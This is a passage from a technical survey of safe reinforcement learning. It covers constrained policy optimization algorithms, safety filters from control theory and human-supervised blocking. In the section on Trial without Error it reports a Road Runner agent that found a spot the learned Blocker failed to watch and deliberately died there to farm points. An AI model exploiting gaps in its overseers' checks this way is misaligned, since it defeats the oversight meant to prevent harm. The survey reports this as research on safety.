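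$$x_1 = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g, \qquad x = x_1 - \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{e + b^{\top}x_1}{b^{\top}L^{-1}b}\Big)\,L^{-1}b .$$

The matrix $L$ defines "closest". With $L = H$, distance is measured by KL divergence, which reflects the change in the agent's behaviour, and with the identity matrix it is measured by the change in the network's weights.

In the earlier example with two parameters, where $g = (1,1)$, $b = (1,0)$ and the longest permitted step is 0.1, the two algorithms compare as follows:

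| Current cost | CPO step | PCPO step | Reward change, CPO | Reward change, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 below limit | (0.05, 0.087) | (0.05, 0.071) | +0.137 | +0.121 |
| At limit | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.071) | +0.1 | +0.071 |
| 0.05 above limit | (−0.05, 0.087) | (−0.05, 0.071) | +0.037 | +0.021 |
| 0.2 above limit | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.2, 0.071) | −0.1 | −0.129 |

From a safe start, the predicted gain of PCPO with the KL projection can't be larger than CPO's, because CPO already finds the best step in the same region. If PCPO does better in practice, it must be for another reason. The last row suggests that the reason may be faster recovery, since PCPO gets back to the limit in one step and CPO needs two. But PCPO's step has a length of 0.21, about twice the trust region's maximum, so the cost estimate behind it is less reliable. This is why the worst-case bound that Yang and colleagues prove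 grows with the initial violation. In this example, the bound on the excess is about 2.2 times what it would be from a safe start.

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO, TRPO, a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty. The tasks were Circle and Gather, with the point robot and the ant, plus two traffic simulations. In one simulation, the agent controls traffic lights and should not keep any light red for more than 7 seconds at a time. In the other, it steers autonomous cars through a bottleneck without holding up human drivers for more than 10 seconds. They report 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward on average than earlier methods. But for the ant and the traffic tasks they show only CPO and TRPO as baselines, so only the point-robot results compare PCPO with the Lagrangian and fixed-penalty methods. Each result is an average of five runs.

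The size of PCPO's improvement over CPO depends heavily on how it is measured. At equal reward, PCPO's constraint violation is 66 times smaller than CPO's on Circle with the point robot and 15 times smaller on Gather. Such ratios can become very large when the smaller number is close to zero. The choice of projection also matters. Measuring distance by weights kept the cost closer to the limit, while measuring it by KL divergence made the reward rise more steadily.

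*Constraint-rectified policy optimization*, or CRPO, takes only one kind of step per update. If the measured cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes a step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and takes a step to lower the cost. CRPO has no multiplier to adjust, and if the first policy is unsafe, training begins with steps that lower the cost.

The drawback is that the policy tends to cross the limit repeatedly. If the policy in the example starts exactly at the limit, with zero tolerance and steps of length 0.1, a reward step puts it 0.071 over the limit and a cost step then brings it to 0.029 below. These two updates gain 0.041 in reward, whereas two CPO updates would gain 0.2 without exceeding the limit.

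### Solving for the policy before the network

CPO approximates its problem because the network's weights affect behaviour in complicated ways. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid this by first ignoring the network. If the agent could choose any action probabilities it liked in every state, the best update within the trust region and the cost limit would be

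$$\pi^{*}(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\mu}\Big),$$

provided that the current policy $\pi_k$ is feasible. $A$ and $A_C$ are the advantages for reward and cost, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. As before, $\lambda$ is the price of cost and $\mu$ the multiplier for the trust region.

Suppose a robot goes fast or slow with equal probability. Going fast has an advantage of 1 for both reward and cost, going slow has −1 for both, and $\mu$ is 2. The probability of going fast rises from 50% to 73% if $\lambda = 0$, but falls to 38% if $\lambda = 1.5$.

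Their algorithm, FOCOPS, then trains the network to imitate $\pi^{*}$ by reducing the KL divergence between the two. It uses ordinary gradient steps without the matrix $H$, so it avoids both CPO's second-order approximation and the error from inverting $H$ indirectly.

Calculating the exact multipliers would require $Z(s)$, which takes too much computation in large problems. In the practical version, Zhang, Vuong and Ross therefore keep $\mu$ fixed at a value they find by trial and error, and adjust $\lambda$ gradually according to whether the current policy's cost is above or below the limit. They also leave out states where the new policy has already moved too far from the old one.

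FOCOPS adjusts $\lambda$ gradually, as Lagrangian methods do, and *CSPO* (2026) accordingly describes it as a primal-dual method. It therefore lacks CPO's distinguishing feature, which was to calculate the multiplier afresh at every update. CPO's worst-case bound on violations also applies in FOCOPS only to the ideal policy $\pi^{*}$, not to the network that imitates it. Zhang, Vuong and Ross nevertheless report that FOCOPS performed better than CPO on a set of simulated robots while approximately satisfying the constraints. They also dispute PCPO's advantage over CPO, noting that PCPO's published results are not consistently better.

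### Putting the limit into the loss

Another way to avoid second-order calculations is to start with PPO and add a term for the constraint to its objective. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, use a *logarithmic barrier*, a term from classical optimization that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches its limit. Their algorithm, interior-point policy optimization, maximises

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big),$$

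where $t$ is a number that the designer picks. The barrier's gradient acts like a penalty of $1/\big(t\,(d - J_C)\big)$ per unit of cost. With $t = 20$, the penalty is 0.005 when the policy has 10 units of room, 0.5 when it has 0.1 and 5 when it has 0.01.

The penalty is infinite at the boundary and the logarithm is undefined beyond it, so IPO needs a feasible policy to start with. Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), two of whom also developed IPO, acknowledge this in their survey, *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. Noise can also make the logarithm undefined later, because a batch with unusually high costs can put the estimate over the limit even when the true cost is below it.

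The barrier also keeps the policy slightly too cautious. In the robot's choice between two routes, the optimum is 20% fast trips, with an expected reward of 5.2. With $t = 20$, the barrier's optimum is 19.2% fast trips, with an expected reward of 5.15. The difference in reward, 0.05, equals $1/t$, and Liu and colleagues prove that with $m$ constraints it is at most $m/t$. Their proof treats any point where the gradient is zero as the global optimum, which is right for the two routes but needn't hold for a neural network. They found that a larger $t$ could increase both reward and cost but slowed learning, and suggested a binary search for a good value.

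Liu and colleagues tested IPO on Circle and Gather with the point robot and on a two-legged robot with a speed limit, using ten runs per task. IPO ended with more reward and less cost than CPO, though CPO converged faster. A Lagrangian method matched IPO's final policy on Gather but fluctuated more during training. It performed worst on Circle, which Liu and colleagues blame on badly chosen starting values.

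Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty that is zero below the limit. Their algorithm, P3O, maximises

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\; \hat J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\hat J_C(\pi)$ is the same estimate of a new policy's cost that CPO uses. This penalty has a fixed rate $\kappa$, but it doesn't have the problem that fixed penalties had with the two routes. Below the limit, each extra fast trip still pays. Above it, each one costs more than it earns if $\kappa$ is greater than 1.2, the Lagrange multiplier at the solution. The best policy is therefore exactly 20% fast trips, whether $\kappa$ is 2 or 200. If $\kappa$ is below 1.2, the robot always goes fast.

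The designer can therefore choose any sufficiently large penalty. Unlike the barrier, the penalty is defined everywhere, so P3O can start from an unsafe policy. But the penalty is zero until the policy reaches the limit, and with a large $\kappa$ the gradient changes abruptly there. A small error in the estimated cost can then determine whether an update increases reward or almost exclusively reduces cost.

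### Approaching the limit gradually

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that reaching the limit too early can trap a neural network in a poor solution, which may satisfy the constraint without earning the most reward possible. They want the policy to follow the *central path*, the series of solutions that a barrier method gives as $t$ increases. For the two routes, the share of fast trips on this path rises from 3.3% at $t = 1$ to 16.7% at $t = 5$ and 19.2% at $t = 20$. IPO stops at the point for its chosen $t$, while their algorithm, C3PO, is designed to continue towards the end of the path.

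C3PO does this with a small change to P3O. If the current policy has $h = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ units of room, the penalty begins once an update is expected to use more than a fraction $w$ of it (0.05 in the paper's experiments). A policy with a cost of 5 and a limit of 25 has 20 units of room, so its cost can rise by 1 without a penalty. If it does, the next update can use 5% of the remaining 19 units. If every update used its full allowance, about 2 units would be left after 45 updates. If the policy is already over the limit, C3PO applies P3O's penalty to the whole excess.

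They tested the algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. C-TRPO, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers, builds the barrier into the trust region itself. The last three columns give return and then cost at the end of training:

| Algorithm | Tasks over the limit | Point, Goal | Racing car, Circle | Ant, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 5 of 8 | 20.4, 28.2 | 29.8, 23.1 | 3,106, 25.1 |
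| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 of 8 | 9.4, 22.5 | 30.9, 31.7 | 3,210, 28.9 |
| P3O | 2 of 8 | 5.7, 17.1 | 0.9, 13.1 | 3,122, 21.2 |
| C-TRPO | 2 of 8 | 19.3, 23.3 | 29.5, 20.2 | 3,019, 13.2 |
| C3PO | 2 of 8 | 23.8, 37.9 | 25.9, 5.0 | 3,043, 15.0 |

Milosevic and colleagues conclude that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier penalty methods and keeps more strictly to the constraints. The results on individual tasks only partly support this. C3PO earned more than P3O on all four navigation tasks, but less on three of the four running tasks. On the task where a car presses buttons, C3PO's cost was 53.4, more than twice the limit and higher than P3O's 40.9. Two of CPO's five violations were smaller than 1, so its record is also better than the count suggests.

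### Changing what the limit covers

All of these algorithms limit the average cost. *Sauté RL* instead aims to keep the total cost of every episode within the limit, which Wachi and colleagues write as

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\Big) = 1 .$$

The agent begins each episode with an allowance of $d$ and subtracts each cost as it occurs. The remaining allowance becomes part of the state. If the allowance runs out, a large penalty replaces the reward. The policy can therefore take a shortcut past an obstacle when it has 20 units left and go the long way round when it has one. An ordinary CPO policy doesn't receive the cost incurred so far as an input, so it would have to treat both situations alike.

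This change affects the decision problem and not the policy update, so PPO or another standard algorithm can train the agent. The agent still has to learn what happens when the allowance runs out, and it can exceed the limit many times while learning this.

Tangri and Calliess use a similar addition to the state in Cantelli CPO, which they call Canary. They want the total cost $C$ of an episode to exceed a level $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. To avoid the noise that comes from counting bad episodes, they use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability for any distribution with a given mean and variance. The requirement becomes

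$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\mathrm{Var}(C) \le \big(\ell - \mathbb{E}[C]\big)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \ell .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below $\ell$. If $\ell$ is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the mean can be at most 30. A normal distribution would permit a mean of about 79.

CPO can limit only quantities that add up step by step, which rules out variance. The square of the total cost can be added up this way if the agent knows its cost so far. If the cost so far is $y$, a further cost of $c$ adds $c^2 + 2yc$ to the square. One more unit of cost therefore adds 1 at the start of an episode but 21 after a cost of 10, which discourages the agent from making a bad episode worse.

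Canary also extends CPO's recovery step. If no policy in the trust region has an acceptable mean cost, the update only lowers the mean. If the mean can be acceptable but the full requirement can't be met, the update comes as close as possible to meeting it while keeping the mean at or below $\ell$. The update optimizes reward only when both conditions can be met.

On the three tasks where they had tested CPO, Tangri and Calliess also tried a version of it that limits conditional value at risk. The table shows the percentage of runs in which at most 2% of episodes went over $\ell$:

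| Task | CPO reward | Conditional value at risk: runs within 2%, reward | Canary: runs within 2%, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | 203 | 0%, 123 | 100%, 81 |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 12.1 | 87%, 6.4 | 87%, 4.0 |
| Frozen lake | 0.96 | 53%, 0.93 | 87%, 0.67 |

Canary was the most reliable method on two tasks and tied on the third, where the other method earned more reward. On the ant and point tasks, none of its runs met the Cantelli condition, but most still met the 2% limit because the condition is stricter than necessary. Assuming a normal distribution instead would have underestimated the frequency of bad episodes by a factor of about two million for the ant. Canary's estimates draw on every episode that has any cost, so they become noisier as costs get rarer. For small $\varepsilon$ (2% in these experiments), they stay stable only if the share of episodes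 with some cost is larger than $\varepsilon$.

### Choosing between them

The main practical differences follow from the form of each update:

| Algorithm | From an unsafe start | Violations during training | Computation | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Lowers cost only, if necessary | Bounded in theory | Second-order | Size of trust region |
| PCPO | Returns to the estimated limit in one step | Bounded, but more loosely from an unsafe start | Second-order, no line search | Size of trust region, type of projection |
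| FOCOPS | Penalty rises gradually | Bound covers only the ideal policy | First-order | $\mu$, step size for $\lambda$ |
| IPO | Undefined | Barrier acts before the limit | First-order | $t$ |
| P3O | Penalises the excess | Penalty acts only above the limit | First-order | $\kappa$ |
| C3PO | Same as P3O | Restricts how fast cost can rise | First-order | $\kappa$, $w$ |
| CRPO | Lowers cost only | Tends to cross the limit repeatedly | Depends on the type of step | Tolerance |
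| Sauté RL | Learns from penalised episodes | No limit before the agent has learned | Depends on the algorithm used | Size of penalty |
| Canary | Lowers the mean first | Bounded in theory | Second-order | Size of trust region |

The later algorithms' theoretical bounds are as loose as CPO's at ordinary settings, so they are a weak reason to prefer one algorithm over another. The algorithms differ more clearly in computation, since the first-order methods need little more than an existing PPO program, whereas PCPO still requires the conjugate gradient method.

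Claims about how much tuning these algorithms need are harder to assess. Yang and colleagues write that PCPO needs no tuning, although it has a trust region and a choice of two projections. Liu and colleagues call IPO's $t$ easy to tune, while Milosevic and colleagues warn that barrier methods can need careful tuning to avoid losing reward. P3O's $\kappa$ has a wide range of good values in theory, but C3PO's experiments changed $\kappa$ on a schedule during training.

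The published results are not comparable enough to rank the algorithms. PCPO's violations, C3PO's average costs and Canary's share of acceptable runs are different quantities, measured on mostly different tasks. PCPO and IPO were both tested on Circle and Gather with the point robot, but even there Yang and colleagues plot undiscounted costs for PCPO, while Liu and colleagues plot discounted costs for IPO. CPO's own results also vary with the software, as the Peking tests showed. An algorithm that beats CPO by a factor of two in one paper may therefore be no better than one that beats it by 10% in another.

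## How do methods from control theory keep each action safe?

Control engineers usually need a machine to stay within its limits at every moment, so a limit on average cost is of little use to them. Many of their methods put a safety filter between the policy and the machine to replace unsafe actions. This can prevent accidents even while the policy is still almost random. But the filter has to detect a dangerous action before the agent tries it, and the information needed to do that must come from equations, recorded data or a person.

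### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is heading for a wall at distance $x$ with speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it can avoid the wall only if

$$v^2 \le 2ax .$$

A filter can allow any action the policy chooses, as long as the cart will still satisfy this condition afterward. Suppose $a$ is 2 m/s² and the agent chooses a new action every half second. At 10 m from the wall and 6 m/s, the cart is safe, because 36 is less than 40. If it coasts for half a second, it will be 7 m away at the same speed, and a crash will be unavoidable, because 36 is more than 28. The filter therefore overrides the coasting. Full braking would work, but a filter that interferes as little as possible chooses the gentlest safe braking, about 1.3 m/s².

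A cart that satisfies the condition can always keep satisfying it by braking fully, because both sides of the inequality then fall at the same rate. A rule such as "stay at least 1 m from the wall" doesn't have this property, since a cart 2 m from the wall and moving toward it at 6 m/s obeys the rule but will soon break it whatever it does. It is difficult to find a condition with this property for more complicated machines.

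### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* $L$ assigns each state a number that keeps falling until the system reaches a target. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to energy, which a rolling ball steadily loses to friction. Suppose that $L$ is positive everywhere outside the target, and that every action available to the agent lowers it by at least $\Delta$. The system then reaches the target within $L(s)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up, and on the way it never enters a state with a higher $L$ than it started with. For a cart under full braking, speed is such a function. The cart loses 1 m/s every half second, so from 6 m/s it stops within six steps. (This proves that the cart stops, but not that it stops before the wall.)

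Perkins and Barto gave their agent a few hand-designed controllers, each of which made progress on the Lyapunov function, and let it learn only when to switch between them. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, because even random switching makes progress.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the upright position, so $L$ was the missing energy. They compared four agents that relied less and less on this knowledge, with 25 runs each and a time limit of about 900 seconds per test:

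| Controllers available | First ten tests that succeeded | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that add energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Those and constant torque | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The first three agents also had a rule that cut the motor once the pendulum had enough energy to coast upright. The most restricted agent was by far the best at the start of training but the slowest by the end. It always had to push in the direction of the swing to keep adding energy, which guaranteed success but ruled out the fastest solution. The other agents could push against the swing to turn the pendulum round sooner, which left more time at high speed, where the motor adds energy fastest.

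A Lyapunov function can also enforce a limit on total cost. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to constrained Markov decision processes. The condition for a policy is

$$c(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\big] \le L(s) \quad\text{in every state}, \qquad L(s_0) \le d ,$$

where $c(s)$ is the policy's expected cost in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. Here $L$ works like an allowance. If it is 1 in the current state and the next action costs 0.2, it can average at most 0.8 in the state after that. Adding up these inequalities over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, and so within the limit. The agent can therefore check a limit on the whole episode one state at a time. The limit still applies only to the expected cost.

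### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. For the cart, $h = 2ax - v^2$. In discrete time, every safe state must have at least one available action for which

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where the designer picks $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If the system starts in a safe state and every action satisfies this condition, $h$ never becomes negative. The choice of $\eta$ determines how quickly the system can use up its margin. At 10 m and 6 m/s the cart has a margin of 4, and the gentlest braking that the filter accepts is:

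| $\eta$ | Share of the margin that one step can use | Gentlest braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of it | 1.30 m/s² |
| 0.5 | Half | 1.64 m/s² |
| 0 | None | 2.00 m/s² |

A smaller $\eta$ also makes the filter intervene earlier. If the cart is 20 m away at 6 m/s and the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter allows it with $\eta = 1$ but blocks it with $\eta = 0.5$.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) combined barrier functions with deep reinforcement learning in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. At each step, their filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. It starts from a rough model of the machine, uses a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate the model's error from data, and allows for the worst error in the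 likely range. If the motors are too weak to satisfy the condition, the filter gets as close as it can, but the machine is then guaranteed only to stay within a larger set that includes some unsafe states.

They ran two simulated tests with two learning algorithms, TRPO and an actor-critic method called DDPG. In one test, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model that overstated its mass and length by 40%. In the other, it drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least 2 m from its neighbours. With the filter, neither algorithm left the safe set in either test. Without it, both went far outside the pendulum's safe range, and there were collisions in almost all the car trials. DDPG never learned to drive well, though, with or without the filter.

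The proof gives safety "with high probability", but a 95% range at each step doesn't mean 95% safety over a whole run. A range of two standard deviations contains the model's true error about 95% of the time for a single prediction. If 100 predictions were independent, at least one would fall outside its range 99.4% of the time. The real danger is smaller than that, because errors in neighbouring states are related and a miss doesn't always cause an accident.

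A more basic assumption is that someone has already found a valid $h$. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation. They also used only barriers that are linear in the state, which excludes even the cart's $2ax - v^2$.

### Reachable sets

If the designer has equations for the machine, a computer can work out the safe set from them. It starts with the set of failure states, adds every state from which no action can keep the machine out of that set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The result is the *backward reachable set* of failure. For the cart, it contains every state with $v^2 > 2ax$. Hans and colleagues called such states supercritical in their work on gas turbines.

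*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* does this for continuous systems with disturbances such as wind. It treats control as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst disturbance within stated bounds. Let $\ell(s)$ be the current margin to failure, for example the distance to the ground. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller plays as well as possible. In discrete steps,

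$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a \min_w V(s')\Big\},$$

where $w$ is the disturbance and $s'$ the state that follows. (The Hamilton–Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version.) The safe set contains the states where $V$ is not negative. The agent can do anything it likes inside this set, and the filter applies the best action at the edge.

The usual way to compute $V$ is on a grid, which quickly becomes too large as the number of variables grows. With 100 points for each variable, the cart needs 10,000 points. A drone with 12 variables for its position, orientation and rates of motion needs $10^{24}$.

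Claire Tomlin's group at Berkeley applied the method to learning on a real machine. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used policy gradient to teach a four-rotor drone to follow a vertical path close to the ground. It never crashed. They kept the grid small by treating the drone as a point mass. They acknowledged that the method scales poorly, but cited other work that makes larger systems manageable by splitting them into loosely connected parts.

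The bounds on the disturbance are hard to choose. Suppose the cart's brakes can slow it by anywhere from 1 to 2 m/s². At 10 m from the wall, planning for the worst case lowers the highest safe speed from 6.3 to 4.5 m/s. If the designer instead assumes 2 m/s² and the brakes provide only 1.5, a cart that starts braking there at 6.3 m/s will hit the wall at 3.2 m/s.

Fisac and colleagues therefore had the drone update the bounds from its own flight data. Their filter also intervenes when new observations no longer fit the model, even if the model predicts no danger. To test this check, they turned on a fan that the drone had never encountered. The drone moved away from the disturbed area when the check was on, but without it the fan could cause a crash, even though the safety calculation allowed for some disturbance. The check can't help if a change is so sudden that the drone has no time to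 retreat, but few of the other methods can detect that their model is wrong at all.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues solved a similar game with a finite number of states. Their approach comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. The designer states the safety requirement in *temporal logic*, a language for rules about the order and timing of events.

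Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second drains out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent must learn to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, and it must never let the tank overflow or run dry.

Opening the valve can commit the tank to 6 more litres, so the filter, called a *shield*, forbids it when the level is above 93. When the water gets low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4, because if the valve closed, the tank could lose 3 litres before it could open again. A program computes these limits by combining the rules with a coarse model of the tank into a game of 602 states and finding the states from which the tank could be forced to break a rule. The shield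 then blocks every action that might lead to one of those states.

The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater, so the shield may be manageable even if the whole learning problem is very large. But the model has to include everything the water might do. If a pipe burst and the tank lost 5 litres per second, the guarantee would no longer apply. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model.

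### Learning what one action does

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted to use reinforcement learning on systems such as the cooling of a data centre, where operators have years of records but nobody can easily write down how past decisions were made. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, they train a small neural network to predict how an action will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature, over a single step:

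$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a .$$

The network's output $g(s)$ is the sensitivity of the temperature to each part of the action. If $C$ is the highest permitted temperature, the smallest correction that respects it is

$$a^{*} = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\Big).$$

This calculation is the *safety layer*. The $\lambda$ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but it applies to one action in one state. Suppose the temperature is 68°, the limit is 70°, the sensitivity is $(2, 1)$ and the policy proposes $(2, 1)$. The predicted temperature is 73°, 3° too high. So $\lambda = 3/5$, the corrected action is $(0.8, 0.4)$, and the prediction falls to 70°. The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. If several did, the layer would have to solve a larger problem or treat them as a single limit.

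They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball in a confined space and two with a spaceship between walls. It allowed no violations in any of the ten runs on each task. They also tried penalizing the agent for going near the boundaries, but violations still occurred at all six widths of the penalty zone. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because crashes kept ending the other agents' episodes early.

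The count of zero violations does not include the layer's training. To train it, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions on each task, ending an episode whenever a violation occurred. They compare this to a real plant, where a cautious backup controller takes over when a reading gets too high. A plant without such a backup would have to train the layer on existing records.

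The layer also looks only one step ahead, so it needs a safety margin for machines that can't change course immediately. In the spaceship's 1-unit-wide corridor, the margin was 0.05. For the cart, a margin of half a metre would be enough only at speeds below about 1.4 m/s. An accurate network also doesn't guarantee a good safety layer. When the researchers collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions were more accurate but the layer worked less well. They concluded that variety in the data mattered more than accurate predictions.

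### A person as the filter

Some dangers are easy to recognise but hard to describe in equations. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent play Atari video games and block any action that would lead to a "catastrophe". After 4.5 hours, the *Blocker*, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over.

"Trial without Error" used catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, such as moving the paddle in Pong too close to the bottom of the screen. Losing a point would be much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. To block that mistake, the person overseeing the agent would have to recognise by eye the game's reachable set, meaning the states from which the agent can no longer avoid losing the point.

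The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, it reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. An earlier version had seemed to work until the agent had played for 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, which earned more points than going on to the second. The agent discovered that the Blocker didn't detect the danger in the top right corner of the screen, and it waited there for its pursuer to kill it. The death rate rose almost to what it had been without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

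The supervision may take too long for more complicated tasks. For Pong, the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophic actions. The person took 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one such action in every 166 observations, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. With a more careful agent that attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

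Researchers who train physical robots also use human intervention, partly for safety and partly to save time when the robot is making no progress. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that the operator in such systems generally still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps human takeover only as a backstop. That should reduce the operator's work, but it also makes safety depend more on a learned assessment of danger. Road Runner shows why the backstop is worth keeping, but Fisac and colleagues warn that sudden handovers to a human pilot often lead to accidents.

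### Taking the filter away

A filter can keep a machine safe without making its policy safe. If the cart's policy always accelerates towards the wall, the filter will brake every time, so the cart will have a perfect safety record but will crash once somebody switches the filter off.

Whether the policy learns to avoid danger depends partly on how the agent is rewarded when a shield replaces its unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, which discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they will stop. Or it can receive the reward earned by the replacement, which gives it no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions. Under both options, the shield has to stay on after training.

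Despite penalties, the agent that Saunders and colleagues trained still attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in 100 after it had mastered Pong. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned learning off and made the agent always take its most probable action. They attribute the continued attempts to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new experience. Another Pong agent, which received penalties but no blocking, had to cause a catastrophe from time to time to relearn how bad it was.

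Cheng and colleagues tried to build the filter's corrections into the policy. After each round of training, a second neural network learned to reproduce all the corrections so far, and its output became part of the next proposed action. In the representative trials they show from the pendulum test, the filter no longer had to intervene by the end. But their safety proof covers only the complete system with the filter on, not the second network alone.

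## Can a learned model or recorded data replace dangerous trials?

CPO, PPO and TRPO discard each batch of episodes after using it to update the policy. Ray and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way, with neither a model of its environment nor stored experience, "must continually experience unsafe events" to learn about them. As the agent gets better at avoiding hazards, its batches contain fewer collisions to learn from.

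Ray and colleagues were therefore particularly interested in methods with a memory or a model. With a memory, the agent can learn from the same collision many times. A model predicts where an action will lead, so the agent can foresee a collision that has never happened. But an agent that relies on these methods may have an accident wherever the model is wrong or the records have a gap.

### Estimating danger from nearby measurements

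In one approach, the agent starts in a place known to be safe and works outwards. It measures the safety of its current position, estimates the safety of nearby places, and moves only where even a pessimistic estimate is acceptable.

The estimates usually come from a *Gaussian process*, the statistical method that Cheng and colleagues used to correct their model of a pendulum. It assumes that nearby points have similar values. For each point $x$ it gives a best guess $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which grows with the distance from the measurements. If $h$ is the lowest acceptable value, the agent may go to $x$ when

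$$\mu(x) - 2\,\sigma(x) \ge h .$$

*BOATS* (2024), on controlling thermoacoustic vibrations, uses the equivalent rule for a cost and interprets it as roughly 95% safety at each iteration.

Suppose a rover rates the ground on a scale where 0 is the lowest safe value. Before it measures anything, every point has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no point passes the test. Somebody has to tell the rover that its starting point is safe. There it measures exactly 2. If the correlation between two points $d$ metres apart is $k = e^{-d^2/2}$, the new mean at distance $d$ is $2k$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$:

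| Distance | Best guess | Standard deviation | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.77 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 m | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 1 m | 1.21 | 0.80 | −0.38 |
| 2 m | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 |

The ground at 1 m is probably fine, but the rover is allowed to go only as far as 0.83 m. If it drives to 0.8 m and measures 1.5 there, the boundary moves out to just under 1.4 m.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the designer thinks the ground can change. Suppose the designer assumes the same correlations at twice the distance. The first measurement alone would then let the rover go 1.67 m. The ground there has about a 2% chance of being unsafe under the designer's new assumption, but a 30% chance if the original correlations were right.

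### Trying only safe settings

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, wanted to find the best setting for, say, a medical treatment without ever trying one whose value falls below a safety threshold. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a *seed set* of safe settings and assumes that the unknown function giving each setting's value can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance. If a setting has a pessimistic estimate of 5, the threshold is 2 and $L$ is 1.5, then every setting within a distance of 2 is safe.

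In each round, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. A simpler rule that looked only for high values sometimes got stuck, because it skipped poor settings near the threshold that would have led to better ones.

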